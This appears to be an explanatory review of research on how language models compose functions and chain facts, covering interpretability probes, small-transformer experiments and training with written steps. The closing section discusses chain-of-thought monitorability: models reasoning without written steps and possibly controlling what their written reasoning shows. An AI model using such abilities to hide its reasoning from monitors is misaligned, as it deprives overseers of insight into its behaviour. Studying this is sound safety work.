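Khandelwal and Pavlick tested language models on 18 composite tasks. Some required combining facts, such as finding the birth year of a film's director or the capital of the country that contains a landmark. Others required translating a word's antonym into Spanish, German or French, or adding 10 or 100 to a number and doubling the result. Others involved spelling or colours. Each prompt gave ten examples of inputs and final outputs, followed by a new input, without naming the functions or showing intermediate values.

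The researchers also tested each step separately to measure the compositionality gap, which is the share of composite questions a model gets wrong among those for which it gets every step right. Press and colleagues introduced the term in 2022, when they found such a gap in the GPT-3 models. For the 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% across tasks.

The table gives the gap for more models on four of the tasks: antonyms in Spanish, adding 100 and doubling, the capital of a park's country, and the birth year of a book's author.

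| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion weights | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion weights | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement slowed with size. Llama 3 did no better with 405 billion weights than with 70 billion. The two reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so they could write down 1022 before doubling it. Their smaller gaps are therefore not evidence that they compose better internally.

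Part of the gap may come from the prompts. A model might be able to add 100 and to double a number, yet fail to work out from ten examples that it should do both. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 with 70 billion weights came much closer to closing it, but a clear gap remained overall.

### Right answers with and without the intermediate value

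To see how a model reaches its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to every layer of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3. They measured the reciprocal rank of the intermediate value, which is 1 if it has the highest score of any token, 1/2 if it has the second highest, and so on. They used the highest reciprocal rank at any layer to measure how compositional the processing was. The model could instead double first and then add 200, so they also looked for the doubled input, which is 1844 for 922.

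The analysis covered only questions for which the model got each step right, and left out six tasks with fewer than ten correct composite answers. In the remaining tasks, the model used both kinds of processing. When it translated antonyms into Spanish, the English antonym nearly always became readable before the Spanish word. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director's name almost never became readable before the year. When it added 100 and doubled, scores for the intermediate value were spread more evenly between the extremes. Over all the tasks, 82% of examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the model usually showed a clear sign of the intermediate value or almost none.

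The model gave many correct answers without any sign of the intermediate value. Across tasks, the strength of the intermediate value's signal accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). In four other models, the figure ranged from 8% to 45%. The intermediate value was also readable in many cases where the final answer was wrong, so computing f(x) did not guarantee that the model would apply g to it.

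Despite this weak link, the two kinds of processing may not do equally well on unfamiliar inputs. Khandelwal and Pavlick chose well-known books, films and people, which the models had probably met often in training. A direct answer can be reliable for such inputs, just as copying the input is reliable from 0 to 6 in the two-shift example. Their tests did not hold out a range of inputs or a combination of functions from training.

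They also tested whether the readable values affected the answers, using pairs of tasks with the same first step. For example, they copied a state from a run that translated one word's antonym into German to a run that translated another word's antonym into Spanish. The score for the original Spanish answer fell by 0.95, while the scores for the first word's antonym rose by 0.20 in Spanish and 0.24 in German. The copied state therefore carried information that the model could translate into Spanish, although it disrupted the original answer much more than it promoted the new one. That information might have been the first word rather than its antonym.

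The arithmetic result was weaker. When the researchers copied a state from "add 10 and double" to "add 100 and double", it mainly made the original answer less likely and the other task's final answer more likely. This gives little reason to think that the model used the intermediate number, even where the logit lens could read it.

### Tasks that a single shift can solve

Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model skips the intermediate value when the whole task is simple in its own representation. A language model stores one vector for each token it reads and another for each token it can output. The researchers asked whether adding the same vector v to every input would lead to the right outputs:

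input vector of x + v ≈ output vector of g(f(x)).

They estimated the shift v from 100 examples of each task and tested it on the rest. The better the approximation, the weaker the signal for the intermediate value (r² = 0.65, and 0.66 on average over five models). If one shift takes the model most of the way from the question to the answer, it may not need to compute the two steps separately, much as two shifts on the same clock combine into one.

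The evidence for this explanation is a correlation over about a dozen tasks, so it doesn't show that the arrangement of the vectors determines how the model computes the answer. The correlation fell to 0.30 when the researchers read the intermediate values by inserting each state into a second prompt and letting the remaining layers process it. They also judged the shift by how closely the predicted vector pointed towards the right output, not by whether it picked out the right answer. Birth years may well have similar vectors, and then a single shift could land near all of them without identifying the right one.

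### Answers that association can't supply

Yang, Kassner and colleagues excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, to rule out answers by association (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*). For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "United States" because her name and the country often appeared together in its training data, or because the country is a common answer.

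*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) instead fine-tuned language models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out the steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. The training text could not have linked an invented subject to the final answer, so these successes are good evidence that the models combined the facts internally.

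Newer models do much better on real facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built questions from facts that are rarely combined, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored below 5%.

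Gemini 3 Pro's score depended partly on filler, the numbers from 1 to 300 written after the question. Without them it scored 46%. The numbers contain no information about the answer, but they give the model more token positions at which to compute. Gemini 3 Pro got 34% of three-hop questions right, while every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Greenblatt had to use a workaround to stop Gemini from reasoning before it answered, and notes a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

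### Exchanging a spider for an ant

These scores show that models can combine facts, but not how they do it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) changed the intermediate value directly in several versions of Anthropic's Claude. One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers could read it in the middle layers. When they replaced the part of the state that represented "spider" with the part that would represent "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

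To find these parts of the state, they used a modified logit lens called the Jacobian lens:

scores = W · norm(Jh).

The matrix J translates a state h from an earlier layer into the form used near the end of the network. The researchers estimated J by measuring how small changes in the earlier state affected later states, averaged over 1,000 pieces of text. The logit lens is the special case in which J leaves h unchanged. In tests on tasks with known intermediate values, the Jacobian lens found those values more often than the logit lens, especially in earlier layers. The tuned lens did worse than both. It is trained to predict the model's final output, so it tended to show the answer instead of the intermediate value.

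On 50 two-hop questions, replacing the intermediate value produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This method avoids the main weakness of copying a whole state, because the researchers left the prompt unchanged and took the direction for "ant" from the word itself, not from another run of the model.

The direction for "spider" might still contain some information about the answer, 8. To check, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate values with swapping the answers. Swapping the intermediate values took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17% of its depth. The model therefore used "spider" before it had computed 8, as a compositional solution requires.

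They also gave Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The intermediate values 21 and 42 became the top reading in turn, followed by the answer, 49. Patching experiments confirmed that the layers where these values appeared mattered in the same order. The prompt stated every operation, whereas Llama 3 had to infer from examples that it should add 100 and double.

The failed exchanges are harder to interpret, because the model may have answered those questions directly or represented the intermediate value in a form that the exchange didn't reach. In a related set of 192 trials, failures were concentrated where the original concept had been only weakly readable. Exchanges of small numbers worked poorly, perhaps because the model computed with them elsewhere or because its working representation of a number differed from the vector for the number's name.

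### A network that reuses its addition

A small network can be explained more completely. Exoo and colleagues traced how their two-layer transformer looked up letters and added numbers modulo 59. The transformer was over 99% accurate on number pairs and letter positions missing from training.

Consider a prompt that assigns 17 to b and asks for b + 19. The answer forms at the equals sign, the last token of the prompt:

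- In the first layer, the token 17 picks up information about the letter before it, b. The equals sign picks up information about the two terms of the sum, b and 19.
- In the second layer, the equals sign looks for a number marked with b and finds 17. It also retrieves 19.
- The feed-forward network that follows adds 17 and 19 and gives 36.

The same feed-forward network adds plain numbers. The internal state just before it for a sum with letters was almost identical to the state for the same sum written in numbers, but not to the states for other sums. This comparison is more informative than copying a state between two inputs to the same task, because the network has to add the same numbers in both prompts but obtains them in different ways.

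Exoo and colleagues then isolated the addition step by giving the feed-forward network the combined vectors for two numbers, bypassing the part that finds the letters' values. The network produced the right sum for 99.94% of all pairs. Linear probes could not predict the answer from the state just before the feed-forward network but could from the state just after it, so the addition happened there.

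The neurons in this step encoded the numbers as waves. For numbers n and m, the theoretical input to one neuron is

cos(2πkn/59 + α) + cos(2πkm/59 + β),

where k sets how often the wave repeats and α and β shift it. The measured inputs matched this pattern almost perfectly. It is the angle-based method that other researchers had found in networks trained on modular addition alone.

The network learned to add before it learned to look up the numbers assigned to letters. After about 5,000 training steps, it could add plain numbers, including pairs that were not in its training data. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, it began to look up the letters' numbers, and accuracy on sums with letters rose sharply. Some letters in new places still caused errors, mainly because the network failed to find the number assigned to b. It learned to do so between steps 14,500 and 16,000. A second run went through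 similar stages, but its late errors involved the letter k.

Learning addition first may have made the look-up easier to learn. Exoo and colleagues study a simplified model that can already add. They prove that the first training step on sums with one letter mainly strengthens the link between that letter in the sum and the same letter where it is assigned a number. Because the model can already add, retrieving the right number immediately makes the right answer more likely, so reducing the training error can improve the look-up.

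The network needed to train on about a quarter of all number pairs, as well as enough sums with two letters, to generalise to the remaining pairs. It can't have done this just by reversing sums it had seen. If the training pairs were a random quarter of the total, about three-quarters of the missing sums would not have appeared in reverse either.

This is the clearest example of a network learning to compose, but two things made composing easier. The intermediate value, 17, was already in the prompt, so the first function only had to look it up. The network also had only one feed-forward step, which came after the look-up, so it learned plain addition at the point where it also needed it for sums with letters. By contrast, the transformers that failed to chain two isolated facts had learned those facts in their lower layers, too early for the second step of a two-hop question.

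### Readable values that do nothing, and hidden values that matter

A value that can be read from a network may affect some tasks and not others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages in languages such as Spanish and found that it represented the name of the language whatever the task. When they replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", the model named French as the language and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

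In the opposite case, Claude used information in a form that the Jacobian lens couldn't read. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, which required some record of how many characters it had written. The lens showed no sign of a number, and swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties left the line breaks unchanged. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the number became readable and the same swap changed the answer.

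Long names can cause a simpler kind of failure. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens look for single tokens, so Khandelwal and Pavlick represented each value by its first token. A director's full name usually takes several tokens, and the first may be a common forename such as Martin. A model could represent the director clearly without that token scoring highly. Failing to find the director is therefore weaker evidence that the model answered directly than failing to find a one-token antonym.

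Searching only the last token of a multi-hop question could miss an intermediate value that the model computed at another token. Liu and colleagues found that the final answer was readable at the last token more often than the intermediate values were. A search for a single shared code would also fail if the network used several codes for one value, as Chang and colleagues' network did when one input affected the output by two paths.

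Sometimes a search fails because the network doesn't need what the researchers are looking for. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) studied a small transformer that had to apply invented rules to symbols that stand for colours. Suppose B means blue and D means pink, and the prompt shows that "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink. The rule S, then, outputs the third symbol's colour, the first's, and the third's again. If A means red, "A S B" should give blue, red, blue. The network answered 94% of new problems correctly.

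Tang and colleagues trained probes to identify which rule the network was applying, but the probes did no better than chance. The network instead used the example as a template. It marked each colour in the example's output with the position of its symbol, so pink became "third" and blue became "first". It then found the colours of the symbols in those positions in the new question. This let it apply a rule to new symbols without representing the rule as a separate object.

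To test this account, the researchers swapped the position information for the two symbols. The network's attention moved to the wrong colour, as predicted, but its accuracy fell only to 76% because other parts of the network did the same job and partly made up for the change. Removing any single attention unit had little effect for the same reason. So an intervention that barely changes the answer is weak evidence that the network doesn't use a value, because the same information may reach the output another way.

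The network's method was also narrow. When Tang and colleagues moved the rule's symbol from the middle of the expression to the front, accuracy fell to chance. Looking inside the network had shown how it handled new symbols, but a behavioural test was needed to measure how far the method extended. Serval (2026) found in *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* that, in image networks, even nearly perfect readings don't guarantee that steps will combine well.

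The best place to start would be a comparison like the one Exoo and colleagues made between letters and numbers. In the two-shift design, f maps 80 to 0, so a compositional network should at some point represent the composite task on 80 much as it represents g alone on 0. The two prompts share an intermediate value but not an input, so a representation of the original input could not produce the match. The experimenter would have to compare states from different layers, because the network might begin g later when it has to compute f first. If no states matched, the network could still be composing the functions with a separate copy of g, as transformers do when they store the same fact in both lower and upper layers.

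## Training networks to write out the intermediate result

Researchers can train a network to write f(x) before the final answer, rather than search its internal states for f(x). If the task is to add 100 and then double, the network would receive 922, write 1022 and then write 2044.

A language model produces one token at a time, and each token becomes part of its next input. Once it has written 1022, the second step is just to double a number in its input. Writing out the intermediate result also removes the obstacle that stopped transformers from chaining isolated facts. If the transformer writes "Michelle", on the next pass the name enters the lower layers, where her birth year is stored.

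Writing f(x) also changes the training signal. If p(a | b) is the probability that the network gives to output a after reading b, the usual training error for a final-answer example is

−log p(g(f(x)) | x).

When the example includes the intermediate value, the error becomes

−log p(f(x) | x) − log p(g(f(x)) | x, f(x)).

The first term trains f directly. The second trains the next step given the correct f(x), even if the network cannot yet produce that value itself.

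The second term still includes x, so the network might ignore the intermediate value it has written. In the two-shift design with numbers up to 99, the final answer equals x in every composite training example, so a network could write f(x) correctly and then copy x. An experimenter could check for this by changing the written value. For an input of 30, f(x) is 50 and the answer is 30. If the experimenter replaces 50 with 51, a network that applies g to the written value should answer 31, while one that copies the input should still answer 30.

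Writing out the intermediate result can't supply information missing from the training data either. In the first version of the example, where training inputs range from 0 to 6, the training data would still contain none of the steps that the held-out inputs need.

### The same functions in two formats

In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of training on the same functions. Each input was a string of six symbols drawn from a set of ten. Most of the functions were bijections, one-to-one lookup tables that replace each symbol with another. Markers before the string indicated which functions to apply. Training examples gave only the final string in the direct format, and the string after each function in the step-by-step format.

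The smallest test used two bijections with 25 choices for each, which makes 625 pairs. A 12-layer transformer trained on 500 of the pairs in the direct format failed on the other 125.

The training data did determine the missing answers. Suppose that the first table F₁ never occurs with the second table G₁, but training includes the other three pairings of F₁ and F₂ with G₁ and G₂. One-to-one tables can be reversed, so

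G₁F₁ = (G₁F₂)(G₂F₂)⁻¹(G₂F₁),

where the function on the right acts first and ⁻¹ reverses a function. If the 500 training pairs were a random selection, each missing pair could be worked out in this way from about 300 different sets of three.

A larger test chained five bijections. Each position had its own four bijections, plus the option of leaving the string unchanged, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences. The table, from a conference version of *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, shows average accuracy over all the sequences, including those in training. Every training set had 100,000 examples, and guessing would score 10%.

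| Sequences in training | Direct format | Step-by-step format |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | – | 75% |
| 50 | – | 98% |
| 100 | 9% | 100% |
| 500 | 21% | – |
| 1,000 | 38% | – |
| 2,000 | 66% | – |

The direct scores are close to what a network would get if it knew only the trained sequences. A network that was perfect on 2,000 sequences and guessed on the other 1,125 would score about 68%, and the same calculation for 1,000 sequences gives 39%. These networks had learned more than a list of examples, because each of the 2,000 sequences occurred with only about 50 of the million possible strings. They had learned each sequence as a single unit, which is a direct solution.

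Ramesh and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of passes through the network. In the direct format, one pass has to apply all five functions in successive layers. A function that can come early or late in a sequence would also need copies in several layers, but each bijection always had the same position, so this can't explain the failure. Ramesh and colleagues also prove that a transformer with one layer per function can compose in the direct format. Their transformer had 12 layers for five functions, so a compositional solution was possible in principle, but training did not find it.

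With written steps, even a one-layer transformer trained on 50 sequences generalised to new ones. At each step, its attention selected the next function's marker and the symbol to change, and its feed-forward network then applied the function. The same layer was reused for every function, as layers are in a looped transformer, but the result of each step passed through the text. Even with written steps, LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, reached up to 100% on the trained sequences but no more than 29% on new ones.

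The direct format did work when one function was a bijection and the other a permutation, which rearranges the six symbols. Training on 250 of 625 such pairs gave 99% accuracy over the full set. Ramesh and colleagues suspect this is because one function acts on the symbols' values and the other on their positions. That difference also means the order of the two functions doesn't matter. A transformer layer applies attention before its feed-forward network, so attention can fetch the symbol that belongs in each position and the feed-forward network can then replace it, whichever function the prompt names first.

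### Functions in unfamiliar positions

The step-by-step network scored 100% only on sequences in which every function kept its usual position. When one of the five functions came from the set for another position, accuracy fell to 11%, about the same as guessing. The network could apply a function as the third step and write the result, but had not learned to apply it as the first. Writing the intermediate value makes the second step visible, but the network may still treat applying a function at that step as a different task from applying it elsewhere.

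Accuracy was higher for a network trained on more varied data, which consisted of the individual functions, ten ordinary sequences and 100 sequences with functions out of their usual positions. On new sequences of five functions, this network scored 68% with one function out of place and 48% with all five out of place. When every position used the same set of functions from the start, training on 50 sequences was enough for 100% accuracy on all 3,125 sequences.

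Training on the functions separately was not enough for a network to compose them reliably, even in the step-by-step format. A network trained only on examples with one active function scored 14% across the ordinary sequences. Adding ten sequences that each combined several functions to its training data raised the score to 93%.

### Stating the rule at each step

In Hu and colleagues' addition experiments, networks that wrote out the steps also got sums wrong if the sums needed a digit step that was absent from training. When the square of inputs left out of training was only 10 wide, models that wrote out the columns did worse than models that gave the answer directly.

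Hu and colleagues thought that these written columns, called a scratchpad, showed the model what to write but not why. Given a line such as "7+6+0=3", the model has to work out that the 0 is the carry from the previous column. In their alternative, rule-following fine-tuning, the prompt includes a short program for adding two numbers digit by digit. The model has to quote each instruction before executing it, then write the updated values. One instruction sets the total to the sum of the two digits and the carry.

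Models trained on numbers of one to five digits were tested on longer ones. With only 100 training examples, GPT-3.5 got over 95% of 12-digit sums right, averaged over five runs. Llama-2-7B, trained on about 500,000 examples, got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, while a version trained on scratchpads got less than 40%.

A score of 95% on 12-digit sums requires about 99.6% accuracy per column, if errors are independent and equally likely in each column. According to Hu and colleagues, the models always chose the right rule but sometimes carried it out wrongly. For example, a model might remove two digits from the end of a list when the program specified one. These errors were more common with longer numbers.

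Half a million sums of up to five digits would include every digit step many times, so longer numbers only required Llama-2-7B to repeat familiar steps more times per sum than in training. To fill in the missing square, a network would have to infer a step absent from its training data. The results on longer numbers therefore don't show that stating the rule would let it do so.

GPT-3.5 could also already add fairly well, getting 46.2% of 15-digit sums right when answering directly. Training it on 100 scratchpads made it less accurate than training it on direct answers, perhaps because a scratchpad starts with the lowest digit and a direct answer with the highest. It did much better with 5,000 scratchpads. Rule-following may have worked with so few examples because the program specified how to combine steps the model could already do.

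### Rewarding only the final answer

In both experiments, the researchers supplied the correct steps. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen et al., 2025) tested whether a language model could learn to chain functions when reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer. The model wrote its own attempts, and training made the successful ones more likely.

The task used 25 string functions with meaningless names, such as "func_16", which removes repeated neighbouring characters. Llama 3.1 8B first learned each function separately. It wrote worked solutions with the definitions in view, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the correct solutions with the definitions removed. They then divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on one group and tested it on composites from the other. The model had therefore learned every function in the test but had not been trained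 to combine them.

The table compares three kinds of second-stage training. Rejection fine-tuning, the supervised method, trained the model on its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems used in reinforcement learning.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
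| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%. The model had therefore learned something that extended beyond pairs, although its accuracy fell quickly with depth.

The comparison does not rule out teaching composition through supervised training. Rejection fine-tuning can use only problems that the model already solves, and the model solved few pairs at first. Ramesh and colleagues' networks also learned from supervised examples, but those examples gave the correct result of every step.

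Yuan and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the answers to three-function problems. Before reinforcement learning on pairs, more than half of the answers ignored the composition, for example by applying only one function. More than a third misread how the functions fitted together. After this training, no answers ignored the composition, and most of the remaining errors came from applying a single function incorrectly.

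With more attempts per problem, the gap between the original model and the one trained with reinforcement learning shrank on problems with one or two functions. But on five-function problems it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. If reinforcement learning had only made the model more consistent at something it could already do, more attempts should have closed the gap.

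Llama's earlier training data could have included similar tasks, but *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* avoids this by training a transformer from scratch on known chains of symbol replacements. After reinforcement learning on final answers, the model solved new problems that it had rarely solved beforehand even when given far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first but levelled off.

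The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved 17% of three-number puzzles. It solved 35% after reinforcement learning on string problems that included pairs of functions, but only about 20% after practice on single functions. A model that had practised pairs of string functions without learning the basics of Countdown failed completely.

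### Why reinforcement learning needs some early success

Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if a model never reaches the right answer. This may explain why the results of Yuan and colleagues seem to conflict with *Select and Improve*, where reinforcement learning helped only after worked examples of two-problem chains. *Select and Improve* started reinforcement learning on longer chains, while Yuan and colleagues used pairs, which their model could sometimes solve from the start.

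*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation. In its experiments on chains of four string functions, reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy even after 80 million tokens of training. Supervised training on composites first brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. For functions that leave the length of the string unchanged, the figures were 48% and 61%.

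The approach also works on mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second depended on the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights scored 69% after reinforcement learning that included the joined problems, compared with 40% after training only on the original ones. For a model with 30 billion weights, the scores were 78% and 58%.

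The paper suggests that the joined problems provide "implicit process supervision". The reward depends only on the final answer, but the model needs the first answer to solve the second problem. This holds only if there is no easier way to get the final answer. In the two-shift design, copying the input is enough in training, so rewarding final answers would not favour computing f(x).

### Where written reasoning still fails

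A composite's difficulty can depend on its shape as well as its number of steps. Park and colleagues studied Countdown solutions of different shapes, such as ((7 − 2) × 5) + 3 and 3 + (5 × (7 − 2)). Both have three operations and give 28, but the nested part is on the left in the first and on the right in the second. After reinforcement learning, models still had more trouble with right-heavy solutions than with others of the same depth. This may be because a model writing from left to right has to choose the 3 before it has worked out the number to add to it.

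Problems that need a new method are harder still. *OMEGA* tested language models on mathematics problems that familiar strategies could not solve. Reinforcement learning improved the models' scores on the kinds of problem they practised, but accuracy on these new problems stayed near zero in most settings. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models. The results still show that a model can write out its reasoning and improve on familiar problems without learning to find a new method.

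### Composing in text and composing internally

A network that composes functions by writing f(x) has not necessarily learned to compute g(f(x)) without writing the intermediate result. Ramesh and colleagues' one-layer transformer applied one function on each pass and had no later layer in which to apply the next, so it composed functions only over several passes, using the results it had written. The smaller compositionality gap in reasoning models may also come from the steps they write.

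A direct test would train a network with written steps on some combinations of functions, then ask for only the final answer on unseen combinations. Success would show that the network had learned more than how to use its own written steps. If training had included no answer-only examples, a failure would be harder to interpret, because the network might not know how to respond in that format.

Large language models appear to get better at solving problems without written reasoning as their pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) improves. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability improved as models' perplexity (their uncertainty about the next token) fell. Some changes to the models' architecture also helped. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could instead make models better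 at controlling what their written reasoning contained.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better prediction goes with more ability to work without written steps. The post also cites a news report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. In the small experiments with invented facts, looping let networks combine facts that an ordinary transformer could recall only separately.

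Pretraining that improves prediction could help a model chain facts internally, but it could also teach the model more direct links between questions and answers. Telling these apart would take interventions like replacing the model's internal representation of a spider with that of an ant.
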